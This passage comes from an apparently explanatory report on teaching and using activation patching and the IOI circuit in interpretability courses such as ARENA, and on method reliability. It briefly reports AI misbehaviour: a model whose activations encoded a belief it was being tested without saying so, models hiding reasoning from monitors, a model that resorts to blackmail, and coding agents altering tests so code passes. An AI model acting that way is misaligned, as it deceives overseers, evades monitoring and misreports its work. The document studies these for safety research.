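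Denoising is generally less sensitive than noising, which can be so sensitive that nearly everything looks important. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ only slightly, which helps with both problems. To confirm a circuit, they instead recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, noising all the components outside it, and checking that the behavior persists.

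ARENA's path patching section switches from denoising to noising, so students who stop before it mostly learn denoising. There is little evidence on which is the better default. Zhang and Nanda's comparison covers only denoising, and they leave noising for future work. Some experienced users have had more success with noising and teach it first.

### Backup heads

Backup heads are a real example of the "either A or B" case. They take over when a researcher disables the name movers, which makes the name movers look less important than they are.

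Backups usually make up for only part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues, in which they made up for about 70%. If a head contributes 2 points to a logit difference of 3.5, disabling it should leave 1.5, but backups that recover 70% of the loss add back 1.4, so the researcher sees 2.9. The head then appears to contribute only 0.6 points. That drop is still noticeable, but the backups in IOI made up for even more of the loss.

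Denoising leaves the name movers running, so it largely avoids this problem, but it also doesn't show the student that the backups exist. Zhang and Nanda ran six experiments that changed the second name, one for each combination of their two kinds of corruption and three scores. None of the six identified any of the eight backup heads. To find them, a researcher has to disable the main heads and then measure which others have become more active.

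Backups also make it harder to say what a circuit is. Wang and colleagues counted them as part of their circuit, but a head that matters only after someone damages the model arguably isn't part of how the model normally does the task. Negative heads cause a related problem, because a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the negative ones can score as well as the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda say that nobody has solved this problem. It may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit, which had no negative heads, came closer to the full model's score than their 26-head one.

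### One component at a time

Changing one component at a time gives clean results, but it can miss effects that several components produce together. The ROME paper dealt with this by restoring several neighboring MLPs at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this gives larger peaks than restoring each MLP separately and adding up the effects. The peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum for groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, and no single layer showed a strong peak.

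They offer two explanations. The layers may do something together that none of them can do alone, or restoring the whole group may block corrupted information from entering partway through. In the second case, the group result makes the computation look more concentrated than it is. They recommend starting with single layers and trying groups only if the individual effects are small, and ARENA's exercise follows the same order.

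Single patches also can't separate direct effects from indirect ones, so researchers use path patching. But path patching can change several routes at once. If three earlier components feed head A, and head B feeds four later ones, the connection from A to B belongs to at least 12 routes from input to output, and patching it can alter all of them. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) introduces Isolating Path Effects (IPE), a method that changes the signals along one complete route without changing the others. It recovered the known IOI circuit in GPT-2. Swapping in signals from a second prompt worked better than removing signals in GPT-2, but there was no significant difference in the newer model Qwen, possibly because the search was not thorough enough for a model with more layers.

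The criticism applies mainly to Wang and colleagues' version of path patching, which works with a sender and a receiver. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' framework already lets users specify any set of paths, including a single one. They acknowledge that it still has the other limit of these methods, which is that it locates the parts of a network that matter for a behavior but doesn't consider what those parts compute.

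### Patching along a learned direction

The standard exercise replaces the whole output of a head. Methods like distributed alignment search, which Stanford's students learn, replace only the part along a learned direction. This is more precise, but it can also produce a convincing result at a place the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) made this argument in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

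A tiny network shows how this can happen. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is always 0, so the network passes x along through the third.

Take 1 as the base input and 3 as the source. The three numbers are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (3, 0, 3) for the source, and the outputs are 1 and 3. Now swap only the part that lies along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers:

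1. The difference between the two runs is (2, 0, 2).
2. Its component along the chosen direction is (1, 1, 0).
3. Adding this to the base gives (2, 1, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as if the swap had transferred x.

The first number differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to move the second number away from 0 for the first time. A training procedure that selects for successful swaps would choose this direction as readily as the third number. But replacing the first two numbers completely gives (3, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the swap has no effect. This is a warning sign, because patching a direction shouldn't normally change the behavior more than patching the full set of activations that contains it.

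Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same pattern in IOI. They trained a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs, and patching along it changed the model's answers, although patching the whole MLP did little. When they removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores, most of the effect disappeared.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov, Lange and Nanda's definition, so the proposed test would reject explanations that both sides accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Still, they credit the original paper with moving the field forward.

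The arithmetic of the small network isn't in dispute, so a successful swap along a learned direction can't by itself prove that the model normally uses that direction. It is still unclear how often such swaps mislead in practice, and which test would catch the misleading ones without rejecting good explanations. Comparing the direction with the full activation and using prompts from outside the training set are easy precautions under either view.

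Learned directions scored well in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, but the result doesn't settle whether they are illusory. In the model Gemma-2, the researchers tested whether activations represent the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search correctly predicted the effect of 79% of swaps, averaged across layers, compared with 43% for swapping the full vector. But the method trains its directions to maximize this score, and an illusory direction that worked on new questions would also score well.

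### What the benchmark found about locating circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) also compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because almost nobody had studied them. Their four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method scores the importance of the model's components or of the connections between them. Mueller and colleagues then build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and replace everything outside each circuit with activations from a second prompt.

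A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit keeps, so a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. One of the benchmark's two main scores is the average distance from 1 across all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. If a method's circuits kept 60% of the logit difference at every size, its score would be 0.4. The researchers also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and scored how well each method ranked the real connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

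| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, color questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
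| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients improve on ordinary attribution patching by measuring the gradient at several steps between one run and the other; the benchmark used five. One version changes the model's inputs at each step, and the other changes its internal activations. A learned mask gives each connection an adjustable strength and trains all the strengths together to turn off as many connections as possible while preserving the model's behavior. Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and mask methods locate circuits best, with the inputs version of integrated gradients strongest overall.

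Surprisingly, attribution patching found much better circuits in Qwen than exact patching, which it approximates with less compute. One possible reason is that exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Another is that exact patching measures each connection separately, and the effect of removing many connections at once isn't the sum of the separate effects. However, attribution patching has the same weakness, and learned masks, which consider many connections together, didn't perform best overall either. More examples might close some of the gap, but exact patching was too slow to run at all on the two larger models.

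Students practice on IOI in GPT-2 small, the only setting in the table where exact patching ranks first. All the good methods score within 0.01 of each other there, so the exercise gives students no reason to prefer one over another, but the choice of method matters a great deal in Qwen on the same task.

The ranking partly reflects how the benchmark measures circuit size. Including a whole head adds as much to the size as including every connection that leaves it, so methods that select whole components produce large circuits. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants a short list of heads to examine. The benchmark also tests circuits by swapping in activations from a second prompt, which favors methods that use the same kind of swap to find circuits.

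### A small model with a known circuit

GPT-2 small takes little compute to run, but in Mueller and colleagues' tests it did well only on IOI. It scored 92% on IOI and 9% or less on every other task, and it got none of the addition problems right. A student who wanted to study arithmetic or science questions would need a larger model, for which exact patching takes more compute and there may be no published circuit to compare with.

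The IOI circuit may also reflect GPT-2 more than the task. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of IOI. A model with two layers and one head per layer did about as well as one with several heads, so the task doesn't require 26 heads. GPT-2 small learned to predict all kinds of text, and presumably solves IOI with parts that also have other uses. Direct evidence comes from a task about the colors of objects, for which GPT-2's circuit shares most of its components with the IOI circuit. This overlap counts in IOI's favor, because what students learn about those heads carries over to at least one other task.

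A known circuit helps beginners mainly by letting them check their code. A swapped variable or a patch at the wrong position still produces a heatmap, and without a published result to compare it with, a student might try to explain it. With IOI, the student can see that head 9.9 is missing and look for the bug. New research problems don't offer this check, so it makes sense to practice on a known circuit first.

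The published answer is incomplete, though. Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later tested its circuit with a version of causal scrubbing. He gave the circuit's heads the correct input, treating their queries, keys, values and positions separately, and fed the paths outside the circuit a sentence with different names. He let all the MLPs work normally because the paper hadn't studied them. The average logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original, compared with 87% under mean ablation in the paper. The standard deviation was 2.13, so if the results were normally distributed, the model would have given the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one about a fifth of the time.

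The three-step algorithm that students learn, which drops any name that occurs twice, doesn't fully describe GPT-2 small. If both names occur twice, the algorithm has no name left to output. The forum post *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't* reports that the model still succeeds in this case, though its author had not yet done any patching to find out why. Wang and colleagues also found that the model usually preferred the correct name even when they added a sentence that repeated it. The 26 heads in their circuit may well explain this, for example if they respond to where or how recently a name was repeated. But a student who treats the three-step algorithm as the one the model actually uses will make wrong predictions about such sentences.

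### Which warnings students see

ARENA's notebook contains some of these warnings. According to the guide arena-in-12-weeks, the notebook's bonus section covers the negative and backup heads, and it recommends a video interview with the paper's authors and the post *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*. One of the post's main lessons is that causal interventions can be powerful but are hard to do properly. The guide calls the post an honest postmortem that includes what the paper's methods miss.

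The study guide arena-in-12-weeks also warns that several bright cells in a heatmap may show the same information persisting from layer to layer, and that a patch can combine activations in ways the model would never produce on its own. Another of its warnings concerns pairs of prompts with similar scores. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are 0.2 and 0.1, a change of 0.05 counts as recovering half the behavior, even though it means almost nothing. The guide tells students not to treat noising and denoising as formal proofs of necessity and sufficiency, because redundant components may compensate.

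University students get some of the warnings from required reading. Berkeley's reading group and Northeastern's Actionable Interpretability seminar both assign Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, which covers the direction of patching, the choice of prompts and the weaknesses of each metric. The Bau Lab's notes for Neural Mechanics present the IOI circuit and the tests Wang and colleagues used to check it.

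ARENA puts its warnings in a bonus section after path patching and the full replication. A student who works through the notebook in order and stops at activation patching will therefore have seen the method succeed on nearly every plot without reading about the heads it misses.

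## How do the courses change what they teach?

A MATS mentor can change what fellows learn by suggesting a different method, and a lecturer can replace one reading with another. Changing ARENA takes more work because someone has to build a notebook for each new topic, and only a few people do. ARENA names three authors for the new material in its mid-2026 run. Callum McDougall wrote the new interpretability exercises and a chapter on alignment science, David Quarel wrote reinforcement learning exercises, and James Hindmarch wrote exercises on AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users.

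McDougall didn't expect to write more in the short to medium term, and he invited others to take over a topic he still wanted to add. After the January 2026 run, ARENA warned that leading techniques in AI safety can become obsolete "within a matter of months". It hoped to hire a full-time content developer that year. Until then, which methods the course taught depended partly on what a few people had time to write about.

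### The expansion of early 2026

The largest expansion in ARENA's history came out around the start of March 2026. Three of its eight exercise sets are about interpretability:

- Linear probes, where students replicate work on how models represent true and false statements, and work on detecting deception.
- Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in plain English.
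- Attribution graphs, which students build from scratch before using a ready-made library.

The other five sets make up the alignment science chapter. They cover:

- emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general
- ways to check whether apparent misbehavior has an innocent explanation
- the reasoning that models write out before answering
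- the personas that models adopt
- AI agents that test other AI models

At one to two days each, the eight sets would take 8 to 16 days. The three on interpretability could fill the interpretability week, which already had nine topics in January, including IOI and linear probes, and eleven in June. The alignment science chapter had no week of its own in the June schedule, and some of its sets took longer than a day.

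IOI stayed on the June list, but people studying online can now easily miss it. ARENA recommends doing its exercises on building a transformer before any of the new sets, and its introduction to interpretability before some of them. It lists no other prerequisites, so a student can go straight from the introduction to attribution graphs without doing the IOI notebook.

### From paper to exercise

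The time between a paper and its exercises varies widely:

| Method | Research published | ARENA exercises available | Delay | First taught at an in-person run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | November 2022 | By mid-2023 | 6 to 8 months | Mid-2023 |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | About March 1, 2026 | 11 months | June 2026 |
| Activation oracles | December 2025 | About March 1, 2026 | 2 to 3 months | June 2026 |

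The activation oracle exercises closely follow a demonstration notebook the researchers released with their work, which probably explains some of the speed. McDougall mainly added one exercise in which students write the code that runs an oracle and another in which they use oracles to compare models before and after training. The attribution graph exercises needed more new teaching code, because students write the functions that calculate the connections and remove the unimportant ones.

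But both sets came out together, so the difference in delay may mostly reflect when McDougall was free to write. Attribution graphs had been out for more than nine months when the January 2026 run began, but they weren't on its list of topics.

A method that a course adds quickly can soon have a newer alternative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced another way to turn activations into text in May 2026, a few weeks before ARENA first taught activation oracles in person. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested,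 which its output didn't mention. The oracle exercises can still teach students how to ask questions about a model's activations, but the tool itself may become outdated sooner than IOI, which ARENA was still teaching after three years.

### What participants ask for

ARENA surveys its participants at the start and end, and has them fill in a two-minute form every day. After the June 2026 run, they most often asked for more material on programming with AI agents, on red teaming (testing AI systems by attacking them) and scalable oversight (supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors), and on AI control. None of the requests ARENA lists is for another circuit method.

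One participant asked whether the course should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. ARENA replied only that it took the feedback on the week seriously and was considering how to improve it. Nine people chose that week as their favorite part of the course, more than chose any other, so one person in 26 is little reason to cut it. The surveys are also better for finding exercises people dislike than methods they won't need, because participants fill out the last survey before they have had a chance to use the methods at work.

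### How research priorities changed

McDougall's team at Google DeepMind changed direction shortly before he finished the new exercises. In September 2025 the team's leader, Nanda, wrote that fully reverse-engineering a model into something people can understand now looked close to hopeless. He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure that drives their important actions, and a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. Researchers with a practical goal can mostly ignore the tail, but anyone who wants a guarantee about a model's behavior has to account for it.

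Nanda also warned newcomers about fads, which he described as lines of work that are popular for a year or so before the field finds their limits and moves on. His most recent example was the series of papers making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, including some of his own. He didn't consider attribution graphs a fad, because he thought that work could still progress. He also told beginners not to worry about novelty in their first short projects, since the purpose of those projects is to learn. By that reasoning, IOI can still be a useful exercise for beginners even if researchers have little reason to keep studying it.

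On December 1, 2025, the team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose eight authors include Nanda, Conmy and McDougall. Over the previous year, the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Google DeepMind's summary of the post recommends starting with the simplest methods and trying more complex ones only after those have failed. Its examples of simple methods include prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, but not activation patching.

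McDougall's exercises came out three months later and cover several of the same methods. Nanda had also worked on the research behind two of the new sets, those on emergent misalignment and reasoning models. The team's research therefore probably influenced the course, but so did Anthropic's alignment science blog, which three of the five alignment science sets draw on directly. ARENA also planned a chapter on pragmatic interpretability for the June run, but its list of what the run covered doesn't include that topic.

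Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The update came out on December 3, 2026, nine months after ARENA's expansion, so it can't have prompted those exercises, but it could affect the next revision.

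Google DeepMind counts reading a model's written reasoning among the simple methods to try first, but Lindsey worries that this reasoning will become less informative because newer models can do more of their thinking unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at thinking without writing it down than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trend continues, students will need methods for examining a model's internals, even if they never try to map a complete circuit.

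### The case for keeping circuits

Some researchers still want to understand networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to the model, including its author's own work on training networks with sparser connections. It also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A course that dropped circuits would leave its students less able to judge or join this work.

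More recently, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons are understandable as they are. For years, many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that understanding the neurons required first training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. Cammarata argues that they misread the main evidence for this. In a preliminary study of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly and test their explanations with large numbers of experiments run by AI agents.

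If he is right, experiments on a network's own components become more attractive, because each component is more likely to mean something. This would support teaching patching, but not necessarily the IOI exercise in its present form, which concentrates on attention heads and barely covers individual neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to the essay and found that the most excited ones often came from people outside interpretability, while some specialists thought it was merely fine. He considers the result important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

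Circuits are also worth teaching however this debate turns out, because students who patch a head and see the answer change learn the difference between finding information in a model and showing that the model uses it. That distinction matters just as much when using a probe or an activation oracle.

### What is left of patching in the new exercises

Most of the new interpretability exercises still have students change something and watch what happens, but few use the standard swap between two matched prompts:

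| Exercise set | What the student changes | What the student looks at |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | A component's activation, using a value from another prompt | The logit difference |
| Attribution graphs | One or more learned features | Whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts |
| Reasoning models | Part of the written reasoning, or the attention paid to it | The rest of the reasoning and the final answer |
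| Personas | The activation along one direction | How the model's character shifts |
| Activation oracles | The oracle's own activations, by inserting ones from the model under study | The oracle's answer to a question |

Attribution graphs are the closest to patching. Each connection in the graph is an estimate of how much one feature directly contributes to another on a single prompt:

contribution of s to t = a_s · ∂h_t/∂a_s

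Here a_s is how active feature s is, and h_t is the input to feature t. If s has an activation of 3 and the gradient is 0.5, s contributes 1.5 to t's input. The graph needs no corrupted prompt because it multiplies the gradient by the activation in one run, whereas attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference in activation between two runs.

The graph is still an estimate, because its features come from networks trained to imitate the model's MLPs and the calculation holds the attention patterns fixed. If the student turns s off in the real model, t's input should fall by 1.5, apart from any effect that travels through other features. A very different result may mean that the heads started attending to other words, or that the imitation was poor. Anthropic's best-known test of this kind used a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features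 for Texas contributing to the answer "Austin". The researchers then did what is essentially activation patching, with features in place of heads. They replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

In the exercises on reasoning models, students apply the same logic to text by replacing one piece of the reasoning at a time and resampling what follows, as in *Thought Branches*. If the model reaches the right answer in 80% of continuations that keep a sentence and in 50% of those that replace it, the sentence raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. A single continuation shows very little because the model's output varies between attempts. Students also intervene on attention to test which earlier sentences a later one depends on, and finish by applying these ideas to a model that resorts to blackmail.

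Activation oracles use the mechanics of patching without the causal test. The student saves activations from one model and inserts them into another, using code much like that in a patching exercise. However, the output is the oracle's answer to a question, not a change in the behavior of the model under study. A correct answer, like a successful probe, therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information.

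### Which exercises to do by hand

ARENA used to advise students to write their code without GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, on the theory that working through details such as the matrix multiplications in attention would give them a much firmer understanding. McDougall still thinks this is partly true, but since the 2026 expansion he has leaned toward recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and do only the most worthwhile exercises themselves. ARENA's new website has a sidebar where students can ask a language model about the notebook they are reading or download the material to use with a different model.

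Students could also skip the course and give a paper to a coding agent. McDougall argues that ARENA's notebooks still offer tested code, a sensible order of topics, and an explanation of how each result fits into the field. They also include exercises about results that go wrong; for example, the emergent misalignment set asks students to work out why an attempt to steer a model failed. He thinks this is important because coding agents write good first drafts but may later alter a test so that their code passes.

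The IOI notebook fits this new advice less well because it supplies the prompts and the score and leaves students to write the code. If a student has an assistant write that code, the main task left is reading the plots. Students would do more of the thinking if they had to choose the corrupted prompt and predict which heads will matter before running anything.

ARENA hasn't reported whether students learn less when an assistant writes the code. Participants in mid-2026 thought they could learn the interpretability material alone in less time than earlier groups thought they would need. Better assistants may be one reason, but the groups also had different backgrounds.

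## Did training make patching the default causal method?

All the programs described so far teach activation patching, and many researchers use it. But courses may teach it because researchers were already using it, and courses and researchers may both favor it because it is easy and takes little compute. Path patching is a useful comparison because the same courses teach it much less.

### What counts as a default

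A default method is one that researchers can use without having to explain the choice. It has three checkable signs: researchers try it first, beginners' guides call it essential, and readers expect to see its results in a paper.

Activation patching clearly has the second sign. In September 2025, it was one of the four techniques that Nanda told every beginner to learn. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for finding circuits generally rely on repeated activation patching or on integrated gradients. The review has 29 authors, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Path patching doesn't have this sign. Nanda left it off both his essential and his optional list, and only one of the five university courses lists it as a topic.

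Readers expect causal evidence, but not necessarily from patching. Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirm them with a causal intervention or a different kind of probe. Patching and ablation are both causal interventions. For circuits, their review lists the IOI paper's tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which Wang and colleagues ran with mean ablation.

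It is hardest to check which methods researchers try first. Sharkey and colleagues point out that circuit researchers go through many rounds of guessing and testing but usually publish only the final account. Other evidence is limited and mixed. Among people preparing for Nanda's 2025 research sprint, the IOI exercises had as many sign-ups as any task on the list. But that December, his team at Google DeepMind recommended starting with simple methods, and its examples didn't include activation patching.

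In September 2023, Zhang and Nanda called activation patching a standard tool for localization, or finding the parts of a model that matter for a behavior. The evidence supports calling it a default for localization, but not for interpretability as a whole. Path patching is a more specialized method that some researchers use to study how those parts connect.

### Six papers from 2026

Six papers from May to October 2026 give some idea of current practice. All of them use patching, so they show how researchers use it but not how often researchers choose it over other methods.

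One, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), is close to the ARENA exercise. The researchers patched GPT-2 small on 30 pairs of IOI sentences, first at each layer and position and then one head at a time at the last word. The three name movers had the largest positive effects, and head 10.7 had a strong negative one. The researchers write that this recovers the known circuit in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, but the full circuit has 26 heads, and this recovers only the most visible part. They also call 10.7 a backup head, although Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover.

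*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied cues that change a model's answer, such as a suggestion that one option is correct. The researchers replaced an attention head's output at the answer position with its value from a matching run without the cue, and counted how often this reversed the change. Patching three heads that attend to the suggested letter reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, only somewhat more than the 10 reversed by patching three random heads from the same part of the model.

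The researchers then froze a second group of heads, which they call writers, and the random heads' effect fell from 10 reversals to 3, so most of that effect had passed through the writers. Path patching uses the same idea of freezing one part of a model to see what passes through it.

Controls are even more prominent in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which examines how models pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. The researchers copied head outputs from a matched "donor" prompt into a target prompt and compared the result with two controls. The first used a donor with the same rule but different tokens, to check whether the patch carried anything beyond the rule. The second patched the same number of heads from outside the circuit. They credited the circuit with an effect only if the matched donor did better than both controls.

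The other three papers use path patching:

- In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), the researchers used it to find four groups of attention heads that help a model keep track of objects. They compared the circuit for an object that the text describes as being somewhere with the circuit for an object that someone puts there later.
- In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers first identified the heads that matter for each part of a reasoning task. They then used path patching to measure how strongly each of these heads affects the later ones.
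- In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the researchers asked how Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, prepares a rhyme before it starts the next line of a poem. They patched one layer at a time, and then chose the heads at the line break that attend most to the last word of the previous line.

The rhyme study shows how the two methods can complement each other. Patching the top five heads in the ordinary way produced about three quarters of the effect of replacing the entire residual stream at the best layer. The researchers then used path patching to isolate the route from the last word, through those heads, to the line break and the output. With five heads, the model switched to the other rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the rate for the full replacement. Adding more heads lowered the rate.

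| Paper | Method | Source of the new values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Correlation to Cause* | Activation patching | The other sentence in the pair | Share of the behavior recovered |
| *Many Biases, One Circuit* | Activation patching | A run without the cue | Number of changed answers reversed |
| *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* | Activation patching | A donor prompt | Size of the rescue compared with two controls |
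| *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* | Path patching | A counterfactual input | Relative change in log probability |
| *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* | Path patching | A corrupted prompt | Average effect of one head on another |
| *Where's the Plan?* | Both | A prompt with a different rhyme | How often the model uses the other rhyme |

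Every group patched in values from a run on a second prompt, as ARENA's students do. The groups differed much more in how they scored the results. ARENA's logit difference compares two possible one-token answers, and some of these tasks don't fit that format. A rhyme, for example, appears only at the end of a line that the model still has to write.

The sample isn't sorted by where the authors trained, so it can't show whether people from ARENA or MATS use patching more than others. Recent projects from known groups used different methods. Fellows in Nanda's stream intervened on written reasoning in *Thought Branches*, Anthropic's team swapped learned features to test its attribution graphs, and academics including Bau used ordinary patching in the MIB benchmark.

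### Can vocabulary or software reveal where someone trained?

The sample suggests that a reader couldn't trace ARENA graduates' influence through the literature by looking for a recognizable way of writing about patching.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* combines features that might have distinguished researchers trained at ARENA from those trained at universities. The researchers patched with TransformerLens, the library that ARENA teaches, and used its name for the location they patched. But they chose the heads with "CMA", short for causal mediation analysis, the term Vig and colleagues used. They could have learned the library at ARENA and the statistics at a university, or learned both from papers and public code.

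The entity-tracking researchers draw on even more traditions. They cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, then at Redwood Research, for path patching. They cite Pearl, Vig and colleagues, and Geiger and colleagues for causal interventions, and Olah and other researchers for the idea of a circuit. They take their labels for the four groups of heads from a 2024 paper by Prakash and colleagues. These citations don't show where the researchers first practiced patching.

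Some terms are so common that we can't tell much from them about where a writer learned them. Zhang and Nanda treat the competing names for activation patching as interchangeable, and anyone who has read the IOI paper might write "path patching".

The software an author uses is also weak evidence that they attended a training program. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the people who publish on circuits attended ARENA, and that 80% of those attendees use TransformerLens, compared with 60% of everyone else. Out of every 100 authors, 8 ARENA graduates and 54 others would use the library. Learning that an author uses it would therefore raise the chance that they attended ARENA from 10% to only about 13%.

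The source that a researcher credits for activation patching looks like more promising evidence of where they learned it. Nanda's early teaching material credited the ROME paper, so a researcher who also credits it might have learned patching from him, but they might equally have read the paper themselves. Nanda's attribution also changed, and by September 2023 he and Zhang were crediting Vig and colleagues. The simplest way to find out where researchers learned patching is to ask them.

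### How two communities came to share a method

Arguments about who should get credit for patching come partly from a split between two groups of researchers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this split through the history of the word "mechanistic".

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in work on image models at OpenAI. At the time, most interpretability research in computer vision used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to affect a model's output the most, but many researchers had begun to doubt these maps. Olah wanted a name to distinguish the study of circuits inside the network from saliency work.

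In language research, the idea was less new. Academics had published analyses of what language models represent since at least 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 a major conference in the field had its own interpretability track. These researchers were already using probes, studying individual neurons and attention heads, and sometimes checking their findings with interventions.

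Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from image models to language models. A community formed around this work, and many members came from outside language research or even outside machine learning. Many worried that AI could threaten humanity and hoped that understanding models would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that many academics didn't know about this work, while the newcomers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

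Activation patching ended up on both sides of the split. In a 2022 guide, Nanda counted it as mechanistic interpretability and credited it to the ROME paper, but he didn't count the ROME paper itself as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe use this example to show that the label had stopped describing a method and had come to describe a group of people. They distinguish four meanings:

| Meaning | What it covers |
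|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Research by people from the safety-linked community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

Patching fits the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic" well, while a linear probe alone meets only the broad one. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that few people still held to the narrow meaning in 2024, and that research labeled mechanistic rarely mentioned causality. The community had even returned to gradients, which many saliency maps are based on, for methods such as attribution patching.

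Saphra and Wiegreffe consider how a paper's lead authors entered the field when deciding which community it belongs to, and they name MATS as a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. They also observe that popular tutorials often begin their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Someone who learned patching only from these tutorials might not know that Vig, Geiger and their colleagues had used it in 2020.

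The two groups are closer now. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash eventually led to a productive exchange in which each side reconsidered its methods. Bau and Geiger co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review, along with Nanda, Conmy, and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey. Stanford invited Nanda and Lindsey to lecture in a course built around causal abstraction. The entity-tracking study cites both traditions in a single paragraph on circuits.

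This makes it harder to tell whether training was a cause. In 2022, a researcher who used forum terminology and cited only forum work probably came from the safety community. By 2026, someone from inside or outside that community could have read the same papers and used the same code.

### The case that training spread patching

ARENA's four runs from spring 2025 to mid-2026 had 110 participants in total, all of whom had the chance to practice the same patching exercise. Mechanistic interpretability is a small field, so even 110 people could influence which causal methods it uses. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found only 23 publications from 2024. The search missed a great deal of work, because many researchers publish on blogs or don't use the term "mechanistic interpretability".

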